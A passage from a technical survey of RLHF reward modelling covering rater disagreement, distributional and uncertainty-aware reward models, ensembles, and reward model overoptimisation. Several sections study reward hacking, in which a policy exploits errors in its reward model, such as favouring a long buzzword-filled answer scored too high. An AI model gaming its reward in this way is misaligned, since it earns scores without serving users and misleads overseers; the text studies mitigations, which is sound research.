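A small drift penalty $\beta$, as noted earlier, turns a mild preference into a near certainty. If A and B start out equally likely, a reward gap of $\Delta$ makes their ratio $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ to 1, which gives A these shares of responses:

| $\beta$ | Raters split 60 to 40 (gap 0.405) | Raters split 51 to 49 (gap 0.040) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
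| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 98% |

The policy is the same whether the 0.405 came from indifferent people or divided ones.

Even at $\beta = 1$, the policy matches the raters' split only if the reference policy gave both answers equal probability. If the reference policy already produced A 80% of the time, the trained policy produces it 86% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this bias toward the reference policy remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They call the extreme case, in which the policy no longer reflects the minority's preferences at all, preference collapse.

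As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues replace the drift penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The best policy then produces each response in proportion to $e^{r}$, which exactly matches the shares that the Bradley-Terry model assigns. In practice, they had to restrict the bonus to responses that resemble natural language. On Llama-2-7B, the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57, and on the smaller OPT-1.3B it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. The policy is still trained to match the reward model, so it inherits any error in how that model represents people.

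Sharpening can also damage a model's ability to express other views on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one of two opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, one for each value. When trained directly on the favoured answers, the models soon chose that side on nearly all held-out questions, including those on new topics. With more training, they also got worse at choosing the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. In both RLHF and DPO, a weaker drift penalty made this loss greater for the same number of training steps.

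Most of these failures occurred because the models could no longer identify which answer matched the view specified in the prompt, not because they refused to answer. But the training data in these runs consistently favoured one side, so the result shows what strong optimisation can do, not how much damage a 60 to 40 split would cause in an ordinary pipeline.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined real disagreement in MultiPref, where four raters judged each pair, and in HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all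 HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause. The table gives the share of diverging pairs for some of the main categories.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
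| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from people's differing preferences rather than careless rating. They inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately with one another about them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, the table shows that much of the disagreement is about presentation. Someone who wants a short answer can say so, so these cases are easier to resolve than disagreements about what a model should refuse.

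They next tested whether reward models could distinguish diverging pairs from agreed ones. They trained models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and treated a small reward gap as a sign of divergence. They scored this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Training on every rater's label did not help, with scores of 0.438 and 0.489. Two larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

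The scores for models trained on every label are surprising, because a Bradley-Terry model can represent an evenly split vote with a reward gap of zero. These models must have failed to predict from the text which new pairs would divide people. Training on every label also made them less confident about pairs on which raters agreed. On such pairs in MultiPref, the average probability they gave the preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

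### Rewards with a mean and a variance

A distributional reward model predicts a range of rewards for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed one version that outputs probabilities for a fixed set of reward values, and another, the mean-variance model, that outputs a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the rewards of A and B are independent, the mean-variance model predicts that a rater prefers A with probability

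$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice. The variance here is meant to represent disagreement between people or objectives, which would remain even with unlimited data.

Under this loss, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the variances. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves this.

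Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of model on more detailed labels. They read the difference $r_A - r_B$ as a tie if it is between −0.5 and 0.5, as a slight preference if it is between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction, and as a significant preference beyond that. Because these limits are fixed, doubling the means and standard deviations now changes the predictions. The model also allows the two rewards to be correlated, since raters tend to judge similar responses alike:

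$$r_A-r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\;\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

During training, the correlation $\rho$ is the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant. The area under the curve between the limits gives a predicted probability $p_k$ for each of the five labels, from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better". If $q_k$ is the share of raters who chose label $k$, the training loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

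$$\sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Two pairs of responses can each have a mean reward difference of zero but different standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call the pair a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts that 20% will call it a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two responses. A Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs a reward gap of zero.

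Zhang and colleagues flagged divergence by comparing the difference between the means with the two standard deviations. They also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 to predict the full distribution of scores from 1 to 5. Accuracy in the table is how often a model gives the higher reward to the response a rater chose.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
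|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean-variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, detailed labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-score classifier | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Detailed labels let the mean-variance model detect some disagreement without losing accuracy. But its AUROC is 0.615, so it still ranks a diverging pair below an agreed one 38% of the time. The comparison with the Bradley-Terry model also doesn't isolate the benefit of the variance, because the mean-variance model was trained on ties and strengths of preference and the Bradley-Terry model wasn't. With the simpler loss, adding a variance greatly reduced accuracy.

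A normal distribution has only one peak, so it represents polarised ratings badly. If half of the raters give a response 1 and half give it 5, a normal distribution with the same mean is highest at 3, a score that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) found both low and high helpfulness ratings on 24% of HelpSteer2 responses. Its reward model refines random noise into a sample reward, and many samples can form a distribution of any shape. The predicted distributions were closer to the raters' than single-value predictions (an average distance of 0.80, compared with 1.03). They had more than one peak for 63% of polarised responses, but also for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point.

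### Policies trained on these rewards

Predicting a spread helps only if a later step uses it. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed this with reward models trained on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured how often the models scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around safety training. An ordinary reward model did so 25% of the time. Their distributional models did worse, at 31% and 32%, when responses were ranked in the usual way. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of each distribution instead penalised those with a wide spread, which lowered the rates to 20% and 13% with at most a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

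Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on their rewards, but later work has trained policies on distributional rewards. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* fixes the scale problem with two extra labels per response, one for whether its quality passes a low threshold and one for whether it passes a high threshold. Suppose a response has an 84% chance of passing a threshold of −1 and a 50% chance of passing a threshold of 1. The only normal distribution that fits both has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.

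Reward models trained on MultiPref then guided the training of a 1-billion-parameter policy, and a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model scored the results. When the reward model had been trained with the extra labels, scores stayed high throughout training. The policy soon began reward hacking when trained with a Bradley-Terry model fitted to majority labels, and also with the plain mean-variance model, so adding a variance was not enough by itself to prevent it.

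Some of the benefit may come from the extra labels rather than the variance, because another reward model or an LLM judge supplied those labels and so added outside information about quality. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the labeller, accuracy on the RewardBench test rose from 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model with soft labels to 80.4%. On PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, it fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. Because one reward model scored the final policies, the experiment cannot show whether they better served people who disagreed with each other.

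Wang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with their model as the reward. It scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while policies trained with two ordinary reward models scored 73.6 and 71.5. On the harder Arena-Hard v2, it scored 2.0 and the others scored 1.3 and 1.0. These gains are small. By default, Wang and colleagues average the samples into a single reward for RLHF, so the spread of the samples isn't used to train the policy, and any gain obtained this way comes from a better mean.

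### Matching a population's answers

Another response to disagreement, called distributional pluralism, is to train the model's outputs to vary as people's opinions do. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example that if 70% of a population holds an opinion, the model should express it 70% of the time.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the answer shares from American opinion surveys. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the original model's randomness, with the same setting for every question, reduced the distance only to 0.17. Jo also trained a model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, which surveys 100 people on open questions. That improved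 the match less, and the model lost some of its creative ability.

A model can also state the right proportions of answers but fail to sample in those proportions. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to match the proportions they state. Adjusting the randomness alone left an error of 0.25 on the paper's two main tasks, and training reduced it to 0.04 and 0.03. The training carried over to survey answers from different countries, though the paper notes that it has a drawback.

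Dierking and colleagues' method maximises reward while keeping the mix of views across responses close to a distribution the developer chooses. An LLM judge decides which view each response expresses. Within each view, the ideal policy favours the same responses that ordinary RLHF would. In their experiments, the method raised reward on one value while bringing the mix of views on another value closer to its target.

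*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can get the overall proportions right while misrepresenting particular groups. Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of an equally large group prefer A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still reproduces the overall 60 to 40 split.

Matching also does not make the average user better off. If 60% of people want A and 40% want B, a model that always gives A satisfies 60% of people. A model that gives A to a random 60% of users and B to the rest satisfies only 52%. In the example with unequal intensities, the average value is 0.74 with random matching and 0.94 when the model always gives B. The case for matching is stronger when the aim is to represent a population, as in a simulated survey, or to keep one opinion from dominating the answers that millions of people read.

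### When a model has to commit

For some decisions, varying the response defeats the purpose. Suppose 60% of raters think a model should refuse a dangerous request, and the model refuses it 60% of the time. Someone who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. So the developer has to choose one response to such requests, even though people disagree about it.

The policy need not follow the majority. Zhang and colleagues give the example of refusing whenever any user thinks the model should refuse. That rule requires the individual votes, or a good prediction of them, because a majority label doesn't record a lone objection.

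An LLM judge may still mark down a model that follows a consistent policy. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues' judge named a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%, so the judge called ties somewhat more often on diverging pairs there. Naming a winner in a diverging pair can be right, since a 3 to 1 vote has a majority. But when raters disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. Zhang and colleagues propose removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, and they used their five-score classifier to find some. Of the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive in WildBench, a set of real user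 requests, 21 involved disagreement about whether to comply.

When the disagreement is about length or format, the model can follow each user's wishes. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for doing this widely, within safety limits that apply to everyone. In the example with unequal intensities, giving each person their favourite response achieves an average value of 1.0, compared with 0.60 for giving everyone A and 0.94 for giving everyone B. Much of the benefit can therefore come from choosing a better default.

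Dierking and colleagues also accept a narrow default when the model knows nothing about the user, as long as the user can override it. For that to work, the model must still be able to recognise and express the other view. They trained their one-sided models further, only to recognise which answer matched a described view. After this training, the models regained much of their ability to take the other side when instructed, and they mostly kept their default.

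## Reward models that cannot signal their own ignorance

A reward model can be uncertain even where people agree. Suppose nearly everyone would prefer one response to another, but the training data contain nothing like either. A Bradley-Terry reward model still gives each response a single score, with no indication that these scores are less reliable than those for responses that resemble thousands of training examples. This uncertainty is epistemic, and it matters most during optimisation, because searching for high scores turns up many that are high only by mistake.

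### How search finds the errors

If a hundred responses are equally good and the errors in their scores have the same standard deviation, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. The problem gets worse when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose all hundred responses have a true quality of zero. Ninety resemble the training data, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other ten are unusual, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2. On average, the highest score will be about 1.2 among the 90 and about 3.1 among the ten. Choosing the response with the highest score will therefore usually select one of the ten whose scores are least reliable.

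Training a policy also favours responses with uncertain scores if the pipeline ignores that uncertainty. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose very many responses share the same true reward, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, these errors inflate the multiplier by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2\beta^2}$, which raises the group's probability as much as adding $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ to its true reward would. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that bonus is 1.25.

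The classic measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a "gold-standard" reward model take the place of human raters, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score pulled further and further ahead of it. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the curve

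$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is 2.7 times as far. So the best policy appears a little over a third of the way to the point where the whole gain has disappeared.

Larger policies did better overall but gained less from optimisation, and the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about as large as for smaller policies. The usual penalty for drifting from the initial policy can keep a policy from moving too far. In Gao and colleagues' setup, the penalty also raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given distance, but they measured no improvement in the gold score at that distance.

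Overoptimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimisation of reward models also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

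### Estimating a reward model's uncertainty

The most direct way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train several and measure how much they disagree. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman, and only chance in the training process could have caused these differences. The members of such an ensemble should agree where the data determine the reward well, but can differ elsewhere.

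Scores from different reward models need a common zero before they can be compared. Bradley-Terry training depends only on score differences, so two models could agree about every pair of responses while one gives scores ten points higher throughout. The spread between their scores would then be large everywhere without reflecting any disagreement about which responses are better. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty estimates, avoids this by adding a penalty that keeps each model's scores centred on zero.

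Ensembles of full-sized models also take a lot of memory and computing, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives as the reason to look for lighter methods. *RewardUQ* compares four methods that all start from one pretrained language model:

| Method | Source of the spread |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | Several small networks, each reading the same frozen language model's representation of the text |
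| Ensemble of adapters | Several small sets of added weights, each adjusting all the model's layers |
| Dropout | Repeated scoring with random parts of the representation switched off |
| Bayesian linear head | One final linear layer with a distribution over its weights |

The Bayesian head has an exact formula. Let $z$ be the list of numbers with which the language model represents a prompt and response. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, and its uncertainty is

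$$u = \sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z}, \qquad H = \sum_{\text{pairs}} (z^{+}-z^{-})(z^{+}-z^{-})^{\top} + \lambda I$$

where $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ represent the preferred and rejected responses in a training pair, and $\lambda$ sets how uncertain the weights were before training. Suppose 99 training pairs differ by one unit along one feature, none differ along a second, and $\lambda$ is 1. A response that has one unit of the first feature gets an uncertainty of 0.1, and a response with one unit of the second gets 1. The estimate is large exactly where the comparisons contained no information. But it takes the language model's representation as given, so it misses any uncertainty about the features themselves.

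*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses quantile regression in its method, UARM, to predict several points of the reward distribution at once. For the 90th percentile, for example, the loss is 0.9 for each unit by which a prediction is too low and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too high. The prediction that minimizes this loss is the value that 90% of ratings fall below. A low and a high percentile form an interval, and conformal prediction uses a held-out set of ratings to determine how wide the intervals must be to contain 90% of them. This guarantees 90% coverage for new responses from the same distribution.

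Optimisation breaks that condition by moving the policy towards responses that the held-out set did not contain. The width of the interval also reflects how much ratings of similar responses varied, so it includes the rater disagreement covered in the previous section. The loss does not force the interval to widen for responses unlike any in the training data, where a warning would help most.

### Turning an ensemble into one reward

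Policy training still needs one number per response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested three ways to get it from an ensemble in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023): the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. They point out that the mean offers little protection. If nine models correctly score a response at 0 and one wrongly scores it at 10, the mean is 1, so a policy can still raise its reward by exploiting the one faulty model. The lowest score prevents this as long as at least one model does not overrate the response.

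The same idea works without reinforcement learning. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) samples several responses and returns the one with the highest score after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to DPO, using the rewards implied by several trained policies. Developers can also send uncertain pairs to a stronger judge, which a later section covers.

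Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three ensemble rules come from one formula. Let $p(r)$ be the distribution of plausible rewards for a response. Imagine an adversary who may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$ to make the response look bad, but who pays $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from $p$. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

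$$\tilde r = \min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities in $Q$ adding up to one, gives

$$Q^{*}(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

so the adversary moves probability towards low rewards. For this distribution, $\log(Q^{*}/p)$ equals $-r/\beta - \log Z$. The adversary's payment is therefore $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^{*}}[r] - \beta\log Z$. The first term cancels the average reward, which leaves

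$$\tilde r = -\beta\,\log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Each of the three rules follows from this result:

- **The mean.** When $\beta$ is very large, $e^{-r/\beta}$ is close to $1 - r/\beta$, and the formula reduces to the average of $r$. Changing the distribution has become too expensive for the adversary.
- **The lowest score.** With $K$ reward models, the effective reward always lies between the lowest score and the lowest score plus $\beta\log K$. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, only the lowest score remains.
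- **The mean minus a multiple of the variance.** If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$ is $e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2}$, and the effective reward is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. This is Coste and colleagues' third rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. For other distributions it is an approximation that leaves out skewness and everything beyond it.

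Suppose eight out of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance (dividing by ten) is 2.56. At $\beta = 1$,

$$\tilde r = -\log\big(0.8\,e^{-2} + 0.2\,e^{2}\big) \approx -0.46$$

The adversary has raised the weight on the two low scores from 20% to 93%. A second response, which all ten models score at 1, has an effective reward of 1 at any $\beta$. The first response has a higher mean, 1.2 compared with 1, but a clearly lower effective reward. If the reference policy gave both equal probability, the ideal policy would produce the second about 4.3 times as often. The first response has the higher effective reward only when $\beta$ is above about 7.

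| $\beta$ | Pessimistic reward | Normal approximation | Optimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.32 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 | 1.78 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 | 1.98 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the normal approximation gives −11.6, although no model scored the response below −2. A normal distribution with this variance has a long lower tail, unlike the ten scores, and a small $\beta$ lets the adversary put nearly all the weight there. In this example, the approximation falls below the lowest score whenever $\beta$ is under 0.4. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to determine the distribution's shape. With five models, the variance estimate alone has a relative error of about 71%. This is a fair reason to use the approximation when $\beta$ is large, but when $\beta$ is small, two low scores can pull it far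 below either of them.

The formula also doesn't determine how cautious to be. It uses the same $\beta$ for the adversary's penalty and the policy's drift penalty, which Hahami and colleagues say they chose for simplicity and is not necessary. A developer might want to let the policy drift far while still trusting the ensemble, or keep the policy close while trusting the ensemble less. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test whether using one value for both works well.

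A developer who cared only about average reward would have no reason for pessimism if the ten scores described the plausible rewards correctly. Average reward depends only on the mean, so the divided response would be the better choice. Pessimism makes sense if a bad response does more harm than an equally good one does good, or if the mean is too high because a search selected the response for its score.

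### When uncertainty raises the reward

The same derivation has an optimistic branch. It has no adversary, and instead averages the policy's multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the plausible rewards. The reward that would produce this average multiplier is

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta\,\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

By Jensen's inequality, this is never below the mean. For a normal distribution, it is $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the divided response now scores 1.78, well above the unanimous one.

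Hahami and colleagues derive this branch by treating $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is optimal, given its reward. Under that assumption, the branch is the correct way to use an uncertain reward when the developer is not worried about worst cases. The $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ it adds equals the bonus that the ordinary pipeline accidentally gives to unreliable scores.

Optimism about uncertain responses is useful while a developer is still collecting ratings. If the policy tries such a response and people rate it, the next reward model will be less uncertain about it, whether the response was good or bad. Without new ratings, nothing corrects the policy when the high scores are wrong.

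### Errors that every reward model shares

Ensembles reduced reward hacking in Coste and colleagues' experiments, and the cautious rules for combining scores worked better than the mean. *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), found similar benefits both for picking the best of several responses and for reinforcement learning, but ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking because some faults appeared in every member. Ensembles helped more when their members already differed before reward training than when they differed only in that training. Using the lowest score could work worse than using the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike.

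The effective-reward formula cannot correct a shared error. If all ten models overrate a response by 1, perhaps because they all score long answers too highly, then $\tilde r$ is also too high by 1, at any $\beta$. The unanimous response in the example would still win if its true reward were −3.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can achieve. If each of $J$ models has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of two models have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the ensemble's mean error is

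$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 55% of a single model's, so the ten are worth 1.8 independent ones. No number of models would bring it below 50%. They then bound how far the score of the best of $K$ responses can overstate its quality. If $v$ is the variance of the mean error and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average overstatement is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, apart from any constant error on the prompt. For $\sigma = 1$, this gives:

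| Reward | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Ten models, correlation 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Ten models, independent errors | 1.0 | 1.4 |

With correlated errors, ten models searched over 10,000 responses have a slightly higher bound than one model searched over 100.

Disagreement within the ensemble measures only the part of the error that differs between models. The expected spread is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(J-1)/J$, so it shrinks as the errors become more alike, while the error in the mean grows. No analysis of the scores can reveal the shared part, because adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores the same. This fits an earlier finding by Gleave and Irving (2022), cited by Afrin and Shihab, that ensemble uncertainty in language reward models was only weakly related to actual error.

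Finding shared errors therefore requires outside information about quality. A stronger judge can supply it, but the judge's own random errors enter every comparison and look exactly like an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with unrelated errors solve this, because neither measure's noise contributes to the covariance between the reward models' errors measured against one and those measured against the other. They suggest pairing an exact checker with a separate judge, since two similar language models would probably make some of the same mistakes.

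### How well the estimates find bad scores

*RewardUQ* tested its four methods with language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but only up to 4 billion for the two methods that needed the most compute. The models were trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, and the final test was RewardBench. Each method gave every response an interval of plausible rewards. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals for the two responses being compared did not overlap. The main score went up for confident correct predictions and down for confident wrong ones.

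The Bayesian linear head came first in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads when trained on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more. The linear head and the ensemble of heads both leave the language model frozen, and both did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than dropout and the ensemble of adapters, which adjust the whole model. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose models, so some of their weak results may be due to that choice rather than the method.

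Improvements shrank as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The predicted preferences were reasonably calibrated, with errors below 0.1, and the errors of the upper and lower bounds were below 0.01. The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The measure penalises a bound only when the true frequency crosses it, so bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would score perfectly.

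The researchers deliberately left policy training out of the comparison to isolate the quality of the estimates. But RewardBench is a fixed set of responses, while a policy under optimisation produces responses selected for their high scores. An estimate that detects errors well on RewardBench could therefore miss them during optimisation.

Pan and colleagues designed UARM for that second case. They start from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of responses to one prompt. GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages the response. In their example, four responses answer a request for a brief tip. The reward model gives a good, short answer a score of 8 and mistakenly gives a long one full of buzzwords a 20.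 The group mean is 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one gets +1.66.

UARM treats the width of each response's interval as a sign of noise. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards to estimate the real variation, $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}$, and replaces the advantage with

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}}$$

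The first fraction has the same form as the standard correction for unreliable scores described earlier. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the bad answer and 1 for the other three. The bad answer's advantage then drops from 1.66 to about 0.40. But the mean $\mu$ still counts the mistaken 20 in full, so the good answer stays below it, and its advantage goes from −0.15 to about −0.22. UARM weakens the push towards the bad answer without removing the push away from the good one. (The paper also divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.64 to get a standard deviation. For a normal distribution the divisor should be 3.29, so the noise variance comes out four times too large.)

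The experiments tested only the reward model. Pan and colleagues ranked the test responses by each method's uncertainty estimates, then measured how well the method predicted the ratings of the least uncertain half. For the method without uncertainty estimates, they used a random half. The table gives the share of the variation in those ratings that each method explained ($R^2$).

| Dataset | No uncertainty estimate | Best rival method | UARM |
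|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM outperformed all the other methods tested, including deep ensembles and dropout, but its margins over the best of them were small. Each method also selected its own half of the data, so the methods did not predict the same ratings. HelpSteer's ratings come from people, and UltraFeedback's come from a language model. The abstract says UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but the paper reports no policy trained with it and leaves that test to future work.

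### Language models trained on uncertain rewards

Banerjee and colleagues did train policies. Their method leaves the reward as it is and makes drifting more expensive where the reward is uncertain. For each sampled response, ordinary training maximises the first expression below, and their variance-aware training maximises the second:

$$r - \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \qquad\qquad r - \sigma^2\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

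Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the reward estimate. So a response with an uncertain score stays close to its original probability, however high the score is. In a toy problem with three possible responses, the one with the lowest true reward had the most uncertain estimate. Across 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, ordinary optimisation produced a policy worse than random choice 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware version.

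They then trained 80 policies with each method for seven combinations of language model and reward source. For GPT-2, the training reward was the average score of the ten reward models, and a larger reward model provided the "true" reward. For Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a prompted language model gave each text a range of scores that a diverse population might assign. The training reward was a random score from that range, and the midpoint served as the true reward. The table shows how often a trained policy scored below the starting policy.

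| Policy and source of rewards | Ordinary | Variance-aware |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten reward models | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

Variance-aware training reduced the variance between policies by a factor of 2.5 to 9, but its average true reward was statistically the same as ordinary training's in every row. This reduction was smaller when uncertainty differed less between responses. Ordinary training had 4.5 times the variance of the variance-aware method with scores from 1 to 100, and 1.8 times with scores from 1 to 10.

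Part of the effect may come from a stronger penalty. On a 100-point scale, $\sigma^2$ exceeds 1 for any range wider than about 3.5 points, so for most texts the second expression probably penalizes drift more than the first. A policy that drifts less will also vary less. Ordinary training with an equally strong average penalty would have separated the two explanations.

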